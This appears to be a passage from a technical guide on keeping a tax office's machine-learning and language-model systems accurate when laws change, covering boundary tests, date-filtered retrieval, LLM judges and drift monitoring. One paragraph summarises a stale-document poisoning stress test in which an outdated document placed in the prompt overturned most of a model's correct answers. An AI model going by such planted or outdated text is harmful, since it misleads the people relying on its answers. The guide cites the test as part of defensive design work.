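The missed 5.4% matters more to a tax office than the half point of accuracy. In a year of claims, it would leave about 780 past approvals labeled valid in the training data, all of them between the old and new caps, where the model most needs to learn that such claims are now invalid. They are only 0.65% of the year's 120,000 claims, so overall accuracy would barely reflect them. The misses may also cluster, for instance in a branch that kept poor records. If the office used the same list to decide whose tax to recalculate, every missed record could leave someone with the wrong bill.

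Lamaakal explains that the mathematical guarantee no longer holds when a practical system compresses or approximates its provenance. That may account for some of the misses, but in a separate stress test the method found only about 97% of affected records even with complete provenance. For a simple cap, the office should run the new rule on every past claim. Full relabelling and retraining took under 17 minutes in the benchmark, and saving 14 minutes once a year isn't worth 780 wrong labels. Provenance is more useful when evaluating a case requires expensive searches or an examiner's time.

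The stress tests also show where the method loses its advantage:

- **Broad revisions.** It was more than eight times faster than full relabelling when a revision affected 5% of records, but hardly faster when it affected 90%.
- **Missing provenance.** With only 40% of the provenance available, an approximate version found 82.9% of affected records. A cautious version has to recheck many more records instead.
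- **Rules that need judgement.** When a computer couldn't decide 80% of the records selected for rechecking, the F1 score was 82.5% with four human labels and 88.4% with 64.
- **Long chains of dependencies.** Updates took about three times as long when a rule followed links between records for six steps instead of one.

### Test both sides of each threshold and schedule the switch

Cases near a threshold are worth testing separately. In the Korean data, Bae's full program matched 89.1% of all disclosures but only 76.8% of those from companies within 20% of their revenue ceiling. Some of these mismatches may be the companies' mistakes, but a small error in a rule or a figure can change the result when a company is near the ceiling.

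The American Rescue Plan Act of March 2021 exempted up to $10,200 of unemployment benefits from tax for people with incomes below $150,000. *Results of the 2021 Filing Season* (2022), an audit of the IRS by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, reports that by May 2021 the Inspector General had found 4,838 returns claiming the exemption for taxpayers whose incomes were too high to qualify. A test case with an income just over the limit checks for this failure.

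The tax office might write these tests:

| Amount | Tax year | Receipts | Right decision | Mistake the test would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | New | Yes | Valid | "Less than" in place of "no more than" |
| 3,001 | New | Yes | Invalid | The old cap is still in use |
| 3,001 | Old | Yes | Valid | The new cap applies to old claims |
| 5,001 | Old | Yes | Invalid | Old claims have no cap at all |
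| 3,000 | New | No | Invalid | The system checks only the amount |
| 800 | New | Yes | Valid | The "share of cap" input misleads the model |

A learned model may fail the second test even after retraining, because it is likely to treat 3,000 and 3,001 almost the same. A written rule that checks the amount before the model runs is more reliable. The office should keep the tests for later use, including after a supplier updates a language model. Zhou (2026) warns in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* that such an update can change a product's behaviour without any change to the product's own code.

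In December, the office can run the new version in shadow mode, recording its decisions without acting on them. The office treats the month's claims as if they belonged to the new tax year and compares these decisions with the current system's. If the current system makes no mistakes on these claims, the two should differ on exactly the 1,200 listed claims. Any other difference needs an explanation, and a changed decision on a claim for 800 would probably point to the "share of cap" input.

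From 1 January, the software should choose the cap by tax year, with the old version still available for late claims. If the new version fails its tests, the office can hold the affected claims or give them to examiners while it processes the rest. The IRS instead delayed all individual returns in 2021, opening the filing season on 12 February, about two weeks later than the year before, so it had time to update its systems.

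### When the published text is not enough

Some wording has more than one plausible reading. The Korean addendum bars firms with the temporary status from a three-year grace period, but it is unclear whether they can have it once that status ends. Bae found no official interpretation. Of the 189 yearly disclosures for which the two readings give different results, 130 fit the stricter reading and 59 the more generous one. The split was close to even before Bae corrected errors in the extracted disclosures. These counts are evidence of how companies applied the provision, but only a court could settle what it means.

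Vernie and Grabmair's method is useful for such provisions before they take effect. A solver lists the cases on which two formal versions of a rule disagree, and a language model turns selected cases into short scenarios for a lawyer. In their experiment, the models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that uses biometric data to categorize people by race for law enforcement. If a new tax provision allows only "reasonable" home-office costs, the office could write a strict and a lenient version, automate the claims on which they agree, and send the others to examiners. This reduces the risk, but both versions may share a mistake.

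Even this approach doesn't work for some standards. German hospitals must perform a minimum number of certain operations, but a hospital that forecasts it will reach the minimum is entitled to continue unless insurers have "justified substantial doubts". A program that checked only the threshold would have refused every site that was below the minimum and had no formal exception, but Bae found that 34% of these sites were entitled to continue in 2021 and 64% in 2022, after the rules allowed hospitals to cite the pandemic.

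Guidance or the law may also arrive too late for careful preparation. On 27 December 2020, less than seven weeks before the filing season opened, an American law let taxpayers use their 2019 earnings to calculate two tax credits for 2020. For the larger credit, the earned income tax credit, TIGTA found that the IRS correctly allowed 2.2 million claims, but paid 13,130 taxpayers a total of $20.5 million too little and paid 900 others too much. An office that expects late guidance can build the new version with the missing value left blank and set a deadline for filling it in. If the value is still missing after the deadline, the office holds the affected claims or sends them to examiners.

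A retroactive rule changes decisions that people have already received, so the affected set becomes a list of cases to reopen. The unemployment exemption covered benefits from 2020, but many people had filed their returns before it became law. The IRS (2021) announced on 31 March that it would recalculate their tax automatically, starting with people eligible for the exemption of up to $10,200 and then moving to married couples and more complex returns. TSCPA's *IRS Completes Corrections Related to Unemployment Compensation Exclusion* reports that the IRS corrected about 14 million returns and issued $14.8 billion in refunds. By December 2022, the IRS (2022) had ended the automatic corrections, and eligible people it had missed might have to file amended returns.

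At this scale, a small gap in the list affects many people. If the 14 million corrected returns had been only 94.6% of those affected, about 800,000 returns would have been missed. In a separate audit, TIGTA found that one programming error had wrongly put 4,308 returns forward for possible examination and left 15,124 out of a compliance review.

Sometimes the new rule depends on facts that the system never collected. After applying the exemption for unemployment compensation, the IRS could grant the earned income tax credit to newly eligible single people without children. But the IRS's *Taxpayers may receive a refund for taxes paid on 2020 unemployment compensation* explains that newly eligible people with children might have to file again. A similar gap arose in 2025, when Congress introduced deductions for tips and overtime starting that tax year. The Tax Adviser's *No 2025 information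 return or withholding table changes under OBBBA* reports that the IRS put off the related changes to its wage and payment forms until 2026. A system that reads only those forms has no new field for either deduction in the first year.

A program can make confident errors when it lacks a fact that the rule depends on. Korean law requires a small or medium enterprise to be independent, but Bae's program had no ownership data. Bae checked 333 yearly reports from 76 companies in large business groups. The program assigned small or medium status in 136 of these cases, while only 12 of the reports claimed it.

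Suppose the tax office's new cap applies only to people who work at home for fewer than 100 days a year, and the claim form has never included a question about this. The office can't identify the affected claims, but it knows there are at most 1,200 a month. It needs to add the question to the form before the first claims for the new tax year arrive. For past claims in that range, it can ask a sample of claimants how many days they worked at home, or leave the claims out of the training data.

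## Make language models apply the law in force on the right date

The tax office also uses a language model, a program trained on a large body of text to produce text, to answer examiners' questions about the rules. The model learned the cap of 5,000 from its training text, so on 1 January the office has no threshold to edit or label to correct.

### Two opposite errors

A language model's training text ends at a cutoff date. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) distinguishes two errors. *Post-cutoff staleness* is applying a superseded rule because the amendment came after the cutoff. *Recency bias* is applying a newer rule to facts that an older version governs.

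Their German test questions include examples of both. In one, a tenant objects by email to a notice of termination in February 2025. The objection is valid because the law stopped requiring a signed letter on 1 January 2025, but a model with an earlier cutoff may have been trained only on the old requirement. In another, a police officer orders a blood sample from a suspected drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. The order was unlawful because the amendment that would have allowed it did not take effect until that August.

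Suppose the training data for the tax office's model ends in September, a month before the legislature published the new cap of 3,000. In January the model will approve a claim for 4,000 that it should refuse. If the office switches to a newer model in the summer, that model may apply the new cap to a late claim for 4,000 from the old tax year and wrongly refuse it.

Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, found signs of both errors when they had models recite Chinese statutes as they stood at different times between 2000 and 2025. The models did best on versions from 2021 and 2022, near their training cutoffs, and worse on earlier and later ones. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LexKairos*, asked eight models which version of a statute was in force on a given date. The best two, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4, answered correctly about 60% of the time. When the question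 named a version and asked only whether it was in force, both were correct more than 90% of the time with their reasoning mode on.

Many amendments leave the answer to a legal question unchanged. *NitiBench+* (Akarajaradwong, Nutanong and Chaksangchaichot, 2026) checked 156,650 Thai court decisions and found that 50.7% cite law that has since changed. The study then gave 13 open-weight models the relevant provision in either its old or its current wording. On a ten-point scale, the current wording lowered scores by an average of 0.45 points where the rule itself had changed, and not at all where only the phrasing had. The average loss is modest, but a single amendment can reverse a verdict. In a 2014 case, a woman claimed her dead sister's old-age lump sum. The law at the time excluded siblings, but the current text includes them.

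### Why search by similarity picks the wrong version

The usual way to keep a model's answers up to date is *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG). Before the model answers, a search program finds relevant passages in a collection of documents and adds them to the prompt. The office can then update a document instead of retraining the model.

Many of these search programs work by similarity. They convert each passage into an embedding, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. They do the same with the question, and return the passages closest to it. For a question with embedding q and a passage with embedding d, a common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between them:

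similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

This formula doesn't test whether a passage applied on a particular date. Article 219 of the French tax code sets the standard rate of corporate income tax, which was 33⅓% in 2018, 31% in 2019, 28% in 2020, 26.5% in 2021 and 25% from 2022. The versions share an article number and nearly all their wording, so their embeddings are almost the same. A question about 2018 matches them all about equally well, because the person asking doesn't yet know the rate and can't include it in the question. On a profit of €1.2 million, the right version gives a tax of €400,000 and the version from 2022 gives €300,000.

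Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, add that most legal search products hold only the current text, in which case the 2018 version isn't there to find. Their benchmark, FiscalQA Pro, contains 32,436 versions of French tax articles, dated from 1938 to 2031 because some enacted changes have yet to take effect. One article on exempt income has 94 versions. Each of the 209 scored questions asks for a figure that applied on a stated date. An answer counts as correct under the strict measure only if it contains both the right article number and the right figure. These are the averages for eleven models:

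| What the model received | Strict accuracy | Right version supplied |
|---|---|---|
| The question only | 3.0% | – |
| The right article, in its current version | 2.7% | 0% |
| The right article, in the version for the date | 99.1% | 100% |
| Five articles found by search, each in the version for the date | 98.3% | 99% |

The gap between 3% and 98% does not describe ordinary tax questions, because Cymbler and colleagues kept a question only if every model failed to answer it from memory in four attempts and the current text lacked the answer. They made one exception to the second condition, as a control. The first two rows are therefore low largely by design. They write at the outset that a leading model will reliably answer 25% when asked about 2018, but they later list this tax rate among the well-known figures that such models memorise, and they avoided such figures in the scored questions.

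The last two rows are more informative because they cover the same hard questions. A model's size and maker hardly mattered once it had search and the right versions of the text, with accuracy ranging from 95.2% for Gemma 3 27B to 99.5% for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The other eight models scored within that range: GLM 5.2, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen 3 235B, Mistral Large, GPT-5.4 and two more Claude models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8.

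The results in the last row come from *date-conditioned retrieval*. A search by similarity and keywords finds the five most relevant articles, regardless of version. A date lookup then selects the version of each article that applied on the date in the question, so the choice of version doesn't depend on similarity. Of the 209 questions, 175 included the article number, which made the search easier than it may be in a real office. For example, a claimant who writes about "my study at home last year" gives neither an article number nor an exact date.

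### Results on German legal questions

Prior and colleagues tested date filtering on questions that resemble short legal cases. A language model drafted 697 questions from six German codes, and legal experts accepted 312. Of the accepted questions, 115 depend on an amendment made after the tested models' cutoff, 113 on an older version of one provision, and 84 on several provisions, at least one of them in an older version.

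The models answered in four settings: from memory, with web search, and with two forms of RAG that discard every version not valid on the date of the facts. One form then selects provisions by similarity. In the other, the model picks them from the statute's table of contents. The table gives the percentage of questions on which a model's legal conclusion received full marks:

| Model and question type | Memory | Web search | Date filter, similarity | Date filter, contents |
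|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1, recent amendment | 40 | 47 | 83 | 83 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, recent amendment | 24 | 63 | 87 | 83 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, one older provision | 50 | 47 | 73 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-5.2, several provisions | 43 | 39 | 57 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, one older provision | 35 | 64 | 79 | 81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, several provisions | 26 | 64 | 74 | 79 |
| DeepSeek V3.2, one older provision | 37 | 40 | 50 | 44 |
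| DeepSeek V3.2, several provisions | 27 | 30 | 39 | 45 |

Date filtering gave the best result in every row, but even then DeepSeek V3.2 got at least half of the older-law questions wrong. These figures also overstate the models' ability, because many questions have a yes-or-no answer that a model can guess. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right conclusion on 40% of the recent amendments from memory, but none of those answers received full marks for reasoning, compared with 46% to 50% with date filtering.

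Web search had no consistent effect. On single older provisions, it raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 35% to 64% and lowered ChatGPT-5.2's from 50% to 47%. With web search, the models did much better on facts from after October 2014 than on earlier ones, which Prior and colleagues attribute to search engines favouring recent pages. DeepSeek had no search tool, so the researchers ran the searches and pasted the results into its prompt.

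### When a case has several dates

Each French and German question contains the date that determines which version of the law applies, but a real case may contain several dates. A court might rule in 2023 on a dispute about a guarantee given in 2016, and the law might have changed in 2021. A date filter works only after someone has decided which of these dates matters.

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?*, tested this decision with TALD-Bench, a set of 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in 2021. In half the cases the court applied the older statutes, and in the other half it applied the Code. The model received the facts and the plaintiff's claims and had to name the provisions that governed, in the right version. Its score for a case was:

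score = provisions named in the right version / all provisions that the court or the model selected

If the court applied two provisions, and the model named one of them correctly and added an irrelevant one, the score is 1/3.

The researchers tested nine models on samples of the cases: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-4.7, LegalOne-8B and three sizes of Qwen3. In their stronger reasoning modes, all nine scored above 70% on new-law cases and below 25% on old-law cases. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of errors were citations of the Code where an older statute governed.

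Lack of knowledge doesn't explain this. Given the text of a provision, the models identified the statute it came from at least 88% of the time, and all scored above 80% on general questions about when the Code applies to earlier events. Longer reasoning rarely helped. Claude Opus 4.6 scored below 3% on old-law cases at every level of reasoning effort.

A short reminder to consider the timing of events and whether the law applies retroactively improved the models' scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro rose from under 15% to about 50%, and GPT-5.4 at high effort from 24% to 42%, but Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum effort rose only from 1% to 11%. An office should include such a reminder, but even the improved scores are too low for it to rely on the model to choose the governing date.

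The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models tested on these three benchmarks are GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and both companies have since released stronger ones. Successive models have not improved steadily. When answering the French questions from memory, GPT-5.5 scored 12.0% and GPT-5.4 only 1.4%, but Claude Opus 4.8 scored 6.7%, slightly less than Opus 4.7 at 7.7%. Akarajaradwong and colleagues ranked 33 models in November 2026, and the best scored 7.78 out of 10 with a search tool and the law in force, but their comparison of old and current wording covers only the 13 open-weight models.

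### A procedure for the tax office

Suppose that an examiner asks the model in February about a late claim for 4,000 from the old tax year. The office can set up its software to work as follows:

1. Establish the date of the facts. For this claim it is the tax year, which is already on record. If a claimant bought a desk in December and paid for it in January, a written rule should determine which date counts. If there is no such rule, an examiner decides.
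2. Discard the versions that were not valid on that date. If a version applies from date a until just before date b, keep it for facts on date t only when a ≤ t < b.
3. Search the remaining texts and give the model the relevant ones, each with a plain statement of when it applies.
4. Require the answer to cite the article, the version and its dates. A program can then check that step 2 kept this version and that any quoted figure appears in it.
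5. Abstain and send the question to an examiner if the date is missing, if no version fits, if two conflicting versions fit, or if the right version lacks the necessary figure.

For the late claim, step 2 leaves only the version with the cap of 5,000, so the amount is no reason to refuse it.

The software should run the search every time rather than leave it to the model. Fan and colleagues found that models with search tools rarely include dates in their queries. In the Thai experiments, access to the law in force helped only the models that searched.

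*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) provides evidence for steps 2 and 3. In a stress test, one outdated document overturned 74 of 83 medical answers that GPT-5.5 had got right without it. This is a good reason to keep invalid versions out of the prompt. Another experiment paired the same document with two dates for the question, one while the document still applied and one after it had stopped. Dates alone had little effect on the answers. If the prompt stated when the document stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B switched to the right answer in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1-70B did so in 47 cases when the statement was in prose and in all 50 when it was in a small table.

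The check in step 4 guards against a model that ignores the text in its prompt. *BLT* (2023) reports that Claude 2.1 returned the original wording of an American statute in 17 of 1,000 trials where the prompt contained an amended version. Later models may do this less often, but the check takes little effort.

The software should also decide when to abstain, since models differ widely in how often they refuse. Prior and colleagues told every model that answered from memory to return a fixed refusal if it had too little information. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 of 115 questions on the recent amendments, and ChatGPT-5.1 refused none. The last condition in step 5 has a precedent in the French data. Cymbler and colleagues set aside four questions because even the right version of the article doesn't contain the yearly figure, which the authorities publish in separate guidance.

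A validity filter can still miss part of the law. Bae explains that legal theory distinguishes a provision that is *in force* from one that is *applicable* to a case, and that an old provision can remain applicable to old facts after its repeal. A filter that dates only the whole document would also keep expired clauses that remain in the text. The Korean addendum on company status, for example, has expired but still appears at the foot of the decree in the current official text. Each transitional clause therefore needs its own dates.

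The office's old guidance notes pose a similar problem. *Vietnamese Legal Ontology* (2026) reports 116 legal answers that quote Vietnam's repealed 2012 labour code even though their dates point to the 2019 code. Before adding a guidance note to the collection, the office should check which version of the law the note quotes instead of relying on its publication date. Court rulings that reinterpret a provision also need dates. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) identifies such reinterpretations as the aspect of legal time that search systems handle least well.

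### Who decides whether a text is current

The filter depends on an accurate record of which text replaced which, and when. Some builders add a second language model, called an LLM judge, to check whether the texts an answer cites are still current. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested four such judges on 48 internet standards that later standards had replaced. Each judge saw an answer that cited the old standard, along with the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. The researchers had removed sentences that stated the replacement.

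With a correct record of replacements, the judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 outdated citations. A simple lookup in the same record catches all 48. The researchers then deleted half the entries, so that the record listed 24 replaced standards as still in force. These are the numbers of outdated citations that each judge caught among those 24:

| Judge | Documents only | Documents and incomplete record |
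|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

The judges did worse with the incomplete record than with no record, and they usually passed the outdated citation without objection. Replacing "in force" with "no replacement recorded", which was true, recovered few of the catches they had lost. Warning them that the record was incomplete brought Gemini back to 22 catches and GPT-5.5 to 23. False alarms also returned, with Gemini wrongly flagging 6 and GPT-5.5 wrongly flagging 8 of 48 older standards that a newer one had updated but not replaced.

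An LLM judge is therefore least useful where the record has gaps, which is where the office needs it most. The office should have ordinary software look up the status of each text. If the office also wants a judge, it could show the judge the documents without the record and have a person review any objection the judge raises.

Sometimes the office has no up-to-date text to look up. German amendments are instructions, such as replacing "3,000" with "5,000" in a certain sentence, and someone has to apply them to the existing statute. This process, called *consolidation*, can take a long time. *Risks and Limits of Automatic Consolidation of Statutes* (Prior, Hof and colleagues, 2025) found that changes in force since 14 May 2024 were still missing from the government's online text of one act on 30 July 2025. People make mistakes with outdated texts too. In October 2019, a German court barred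 evening matches at Freiburg's new football stadium under noise limits that a revised regulation had relaxed two years earlier.

The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini apply amendments to four German codes and compared the results with the published texts:

| Task | All four codes | Income Tax Act |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match after one amendment | 50.3% | 30.2% |
| Exact match after a chain of amendments | 20.5% | 2.4% |

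Some mismatches were only differences in punctuation, but a legal expert who reviewed 100 of them judged that 48 changed the law materially. If that sample is typical, about a quarter of the single amendments produced a text that materially misstates the law. Automated similarity scores of 93% to 99% did little to reveal these errors, since a wrong digit in a tax cap barely changes the score.

GPT-4.1-mini is a small, older model, and errors in extracting text from PDF files lowered the results, especially for the Income Tax Act. A newer model with cleaner input would probably do better. Even so, the office should treat a machine-consolidated text as a draft. Before the text enters the collection with a validity date, a lawyer should compare it with the official gazette and the office should run its boundary tests.

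## Watch inputs and outputs while the right answers are unknown

This preparation depends on the office learning about the new rule. Suppose the notice about the lower cap never reaches the people who run the software. They can see which claims arrive and what the system decides, but they won't know which decisions were wrong until examiners recheck some. Waits like this are common. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) puts them at 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. In the meantime, many organisations compare new cases with *reference data*, a sample from an earlier period when the system worked well, and investigate when the two differ.

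### Four ways to compare new claims with old ones

The *population stability index* (PSI), a standard tool in banking, sorts cases into bins, for example by amount. If pᵢ is the share of reference cases in bin i and qᵢ is the share of new cases, then

PSI = Σᵢ (pᵢ − qᵢ) × ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

No term can be negative, so a gain in one bin never cancels a loss in another. PSI is 0 when all the shares match. Many teams raise an alarm above 0.2, while *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) gives 0.25 as the usual threshold for a substantial change. PSI works equally well on the system's scores. It misses movement within a bin.

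The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test needs no bins. For every amount a, it takes the share of claims at or below a in each sample, F_old(a) and F_new(a), and reports the largest gap:

D = maxₐ |F_old(a) − F_new(a)|

Both methods examine one input at a time. If large claims used to come from the self-employed and now come from employees, but the overall mix of amounts and of occupations stays the same, neither method will detect the change.

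*Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole cases. It uses a function k, called a kernel, that scores how similar two cases are:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If both samples come from the same distribution, a new claim resembles an old claim as much as it resembles another new one, and the result is close to zero. The program shuffles the cases between the two samples many times and recalculates the result each time to find out how large a value chance alone can produce.

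The fourth monitor is a classifier trained to tell old cases from new ones. An AUC clearly above 0.5 means the two groups differ. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, warns against giving such a classifier any input that always grows with time, because that input alone would separate any two periods. The tax year causes the same problem. A classifier that uses it would distinguish January's claims from December's almost perfectly every year, whether or not a rule had changed.

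### Unchanged claims, wrong decisions

Suppose again that the lower cap applies to every claim the office decides from 1 January. Claimants file in January exactly as they did in December, but by April many have learned to claim just under 3,000. The software applies the old cap throughout.

| Amount claimed | December | January | April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,500 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Above 2,500 and up to 3,000 | 10% | 10% | 18% |
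| Above 3,000 and up to 5,000 | 12% | 12% | 4% |
| Any other amount | 18% | 18% | 18% |
| **PSI compared with December** | – | 0 | 0.135 |
| **Error rate** | 2% | 13.8% | 5.9% |

Only two bins contribute to the PSI for April:

(0.10 − 0.18) × ln(0.10 / 0.18) + (0.12 − 0.04) × ln(0.12 / 0.04) = 0.047 + 0.088 = 0.135

This is still below the alarm line of 0.2. The error rate has fallen to 0.96 × 2% + 4%, or about 5.9%, because fewer claims now lie between the two caps. PSI is therefore zero when the error rate is highest, and rises as the error rate falls. A lower alarm line would detect the shift in April but could not detect the more important one in January.

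Monitoring the system's outputs doesn't help either. The system computes its decisions and confidence scores from the inputs, so if the distribution of inputs stays the same, the approval rate and the distribution of scores do too. Oda tested a classifier monitor on artificial data streams of 20,000 cases with a change halfway through. The monitor detected a change in the case mix within 1,000 cases, but missed every change in the rule.

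Solozobov demonstrated the same limit on 1.37 million loans from 2008 to 2018, using PSI for the inputs, PSI for the scores, and two measures of the model's confidence. Reversing up to a quarter of the recorded outcomes changed none of the four readings. This was inevitable because none of the monitors uses the outcomes, so the experiment is mainly a check on the software. In a companion test on fraud data, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* reports no detection in any of five periods, even though the altered labels cut the recorded fraud rate from 3.6% to 0.2%.

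Input monitors are still worth having, because many real events change the inputs and the right answers together. In *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models*, Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2024) give this as the reason engineers use input shifts as a warning sign of concept drift. They add that the size of the input shift is a poor guide to the size of the concept drift. The warning also comes three months late at the tax office.

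### How often the monitors raise false alarms

A monitor can also alarm when nothing has changed. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring with about 30,000 census records and 14 input features. Each day's batch was a random draw from the same records, so every alarm was false. The study covered the four monitors above and a fifth, least-squares density difference (LSDD), which estimates the difference between two distributions directly. These are the average numbers of days with an alarm, out of 30:

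| Monitor | 50 cases a day | 100 | 150 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, alarm line 0.2 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 |
| Classifier, alarm at AUC 0.6 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| KS | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The result for PSI has a mathematical explanation. Karasan and Hekimoğlu (2026), in *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures*, confirm by simulation an earlier result about how PSI varies by chance. With B bins, m reference cases and n new cases from an unchanged population, it approximately follows

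PSI ~ (1/m + 1/n) × χ²(B − 1)

where χ²(B − 1) is a chi-square variable, whose average is B − 1. Singh used ten bins, so with batches of 50 the average PSI is about 9 × 1/50, or 0.18, for each feature. If one of 14 features above 0.2 is enough for an alarm, there will be one almost every day. The formula doesn't explain everything, though. For batches of 100 it predicts alarms on about 7 days if the features are independent, and Singh counted 29. Rare values that leave some bins almost empty are a likely cause, since the formula needs at least five expected cases in each bin.

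A monitor that raises few alarms may be missing drift. Singh tested detection by gradually shifting the ages in the data by 5 to 20 years. At best, the KS test raised an alarm on 90% of the days with drift and the classifier on 46%, while MMD detected almost nothing at its default settings. But only one feature drifted, which favours a test that examines features separately. The KS test would be at a disadvantage in detecting a change in how features combine.

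The study also used only one dataset and five random seeds, and its treatment of multiple testing is unreliable. A Bonferroni correction divides the accepted false-alarm rate by the number of tests. For 14 features this gives 0.05 / 14, or about 0.0036, but Singh reports a threshold of 0.007. Singh also writes that the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the tables show identical counts with and without it. The uncorrected KS counts look too low as well. Fourteen independent tests at 5% should produce at least one false alarm on about half of all days, so the software may have applied a correction in both versions. The steep fall in PSI alarms is more reliable because it agrees with the theory and doesn't involve the correction.

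A PSI alarm threshold of 0.2 is too high for the tax office's 10,000 monthly claims and too low for its 100 monthly home-office claims. With four bins and 10,000 claims in each month, PSI exceeds 0.0016 by chance only 5% of the time, so April's 0.135 is certainly a real shift. The KS test would flag it too, because the gap is at least 0.08 and the threshold is about 0.02. But with 100 home-office claims a month, comparing two months in ten bins gives an average PSI of 0.18 even when nothing has changed. Karasan and Hekimoğlu recommend at least 400 cases in each sample. With 200, PSI detected a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation in only 32% of trials, compared with 96% for samples of 1,000.

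The office should therefore calculate the chance level for each group it monitors. It should also set a separate minimum size for shifts it will investigate, because in large samples almost any difference is statistically significant. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every KS test was highly significant but none of the shifts mattered in practice. Daily checks add more false alarms unless the office uses an anytime-valid test, whose false-alarm limit holds however often the office checks.

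### Finding the cause of an alarm

In Singh's experiment only chance caused false alarms, but real populations also change. Solozobov compared each year of loans with 2008. PSI for the inputs was above 0.5 in every later year, and from 2012 all four monitors stayed above their alarm lines. The combined alert was then at its maximum, so a new fault could not raise it. The office can avoid this by comparing each month with the previous month and with the same month a year earlier. It should also keep one fixed reference period, because comparing neighbouring months can miss a slow change.

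Engineers can rarely identify the cause of an alarm from the data alone. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a review of 94 studies, describes an online shop where page visits by younger users suddenly drop. An advertising campaign aimed at older shoppers may have changed the traffic temporarily, in which case the engineers can wait. A competitor's sale may have changed what young customers want, so that the model needs retraining. Or someone may have changed the format of a database table, and the engineers need to repair it. Choosing between these explanations takes information from outside the model, such as error logs and campaign dates.

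The tax office can look for these signs:

| Possible cause | Sign in the claims | Where to check | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-pipeline fault | Amounts from one branch rise a hundredfold overnight | Release notes and error logs | Repair the scanner and correct the records |
| Season | The same shift happened last January | Last year's claims | Keep the model and compare with the same month |
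| New population | Occupation, expense type and amount all change | Legal calendar, new registrations | Check decisions for the new group |
| Recoding | One expense code disappears as another appears | Supplier's notices | Map the codes and rerun the tests |
| Response to a rule | Claims gather just below one figure | Legal calendar | Compare the old and new rules |

The pipeline is worth checking first, because a fault there can look like any of the others. The office can process a set of stored claim forms with both the old and the new version of its data software. If the same form produces different recorded facts, the pipeline has changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses comparisons of this kind, together with logs of which lookups failed, how old the data were and which software version processed each record.

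The same paper shows that the largest alarm isn't always the most urgent. It follows a model that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service, with five simulated faults over twelve weeks. In week 6, the lookup of user profiles was failing for a substantial share of records, but repairing it would have helped little, while correcting a change in the payment codes would have helped the most. In week 12, restoring an outdated activity table to its normal state would have lowered the F1 score.

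In *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models*, Leest and colleagues propose that experts describe likely events in advance and estimate how each would change the inputs. In a scenario for a lower cap, the tax office's experts might estimate that half the claims between the new and old caps would move below the new one. After an alarm, the software calculates a Bayes factor for each scenario, which is the probability of the new data under that scenario divided by their probability under the reference data. The evidence for the method comes only from simulations, where it worked best when the experts' estimates were accurate or when experts with poor estimates said they were unsure.

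A rule change may not trigger any alarm, so each effective date on the legal calendar should also prompt a check of the system's decisions.

### Estimating the error rate without answers

Other methods estimate the error rate itself. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes one that uses the model's own confidence. The method sets a confidence threshold so that, among old cases with known answers, the share below the threshold equals the model's error rate. The share of new cases below the same threshold is the estimated error rate on those cases. On image and language benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

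Suppose 2% of the tax office's December claims have a confidence below 0.7, matching the error rate of 2%. January's claims are the same, so the share below 0.7 and the estimated error rate both stay at 2%, but the true error rate is 13.8%.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that trains a second model to predict where the first makes large errors, and raises an alarm when such cases become more common. This would suit the office when the self-employed share of claims rises from 10% to 40%, because the second model could have learned that the system often errs on those claims. On artificial shifts, the method detected 83% of the harmful ones, and 11% of its alarms were false. When income classifiers, each trained on census data from one American state, were applied to other states and years, it detected 48% of the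 harmful shifts, with about 2% false alarms. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that no harmful shift has occurred, even for the kinds of shift that suit the method.

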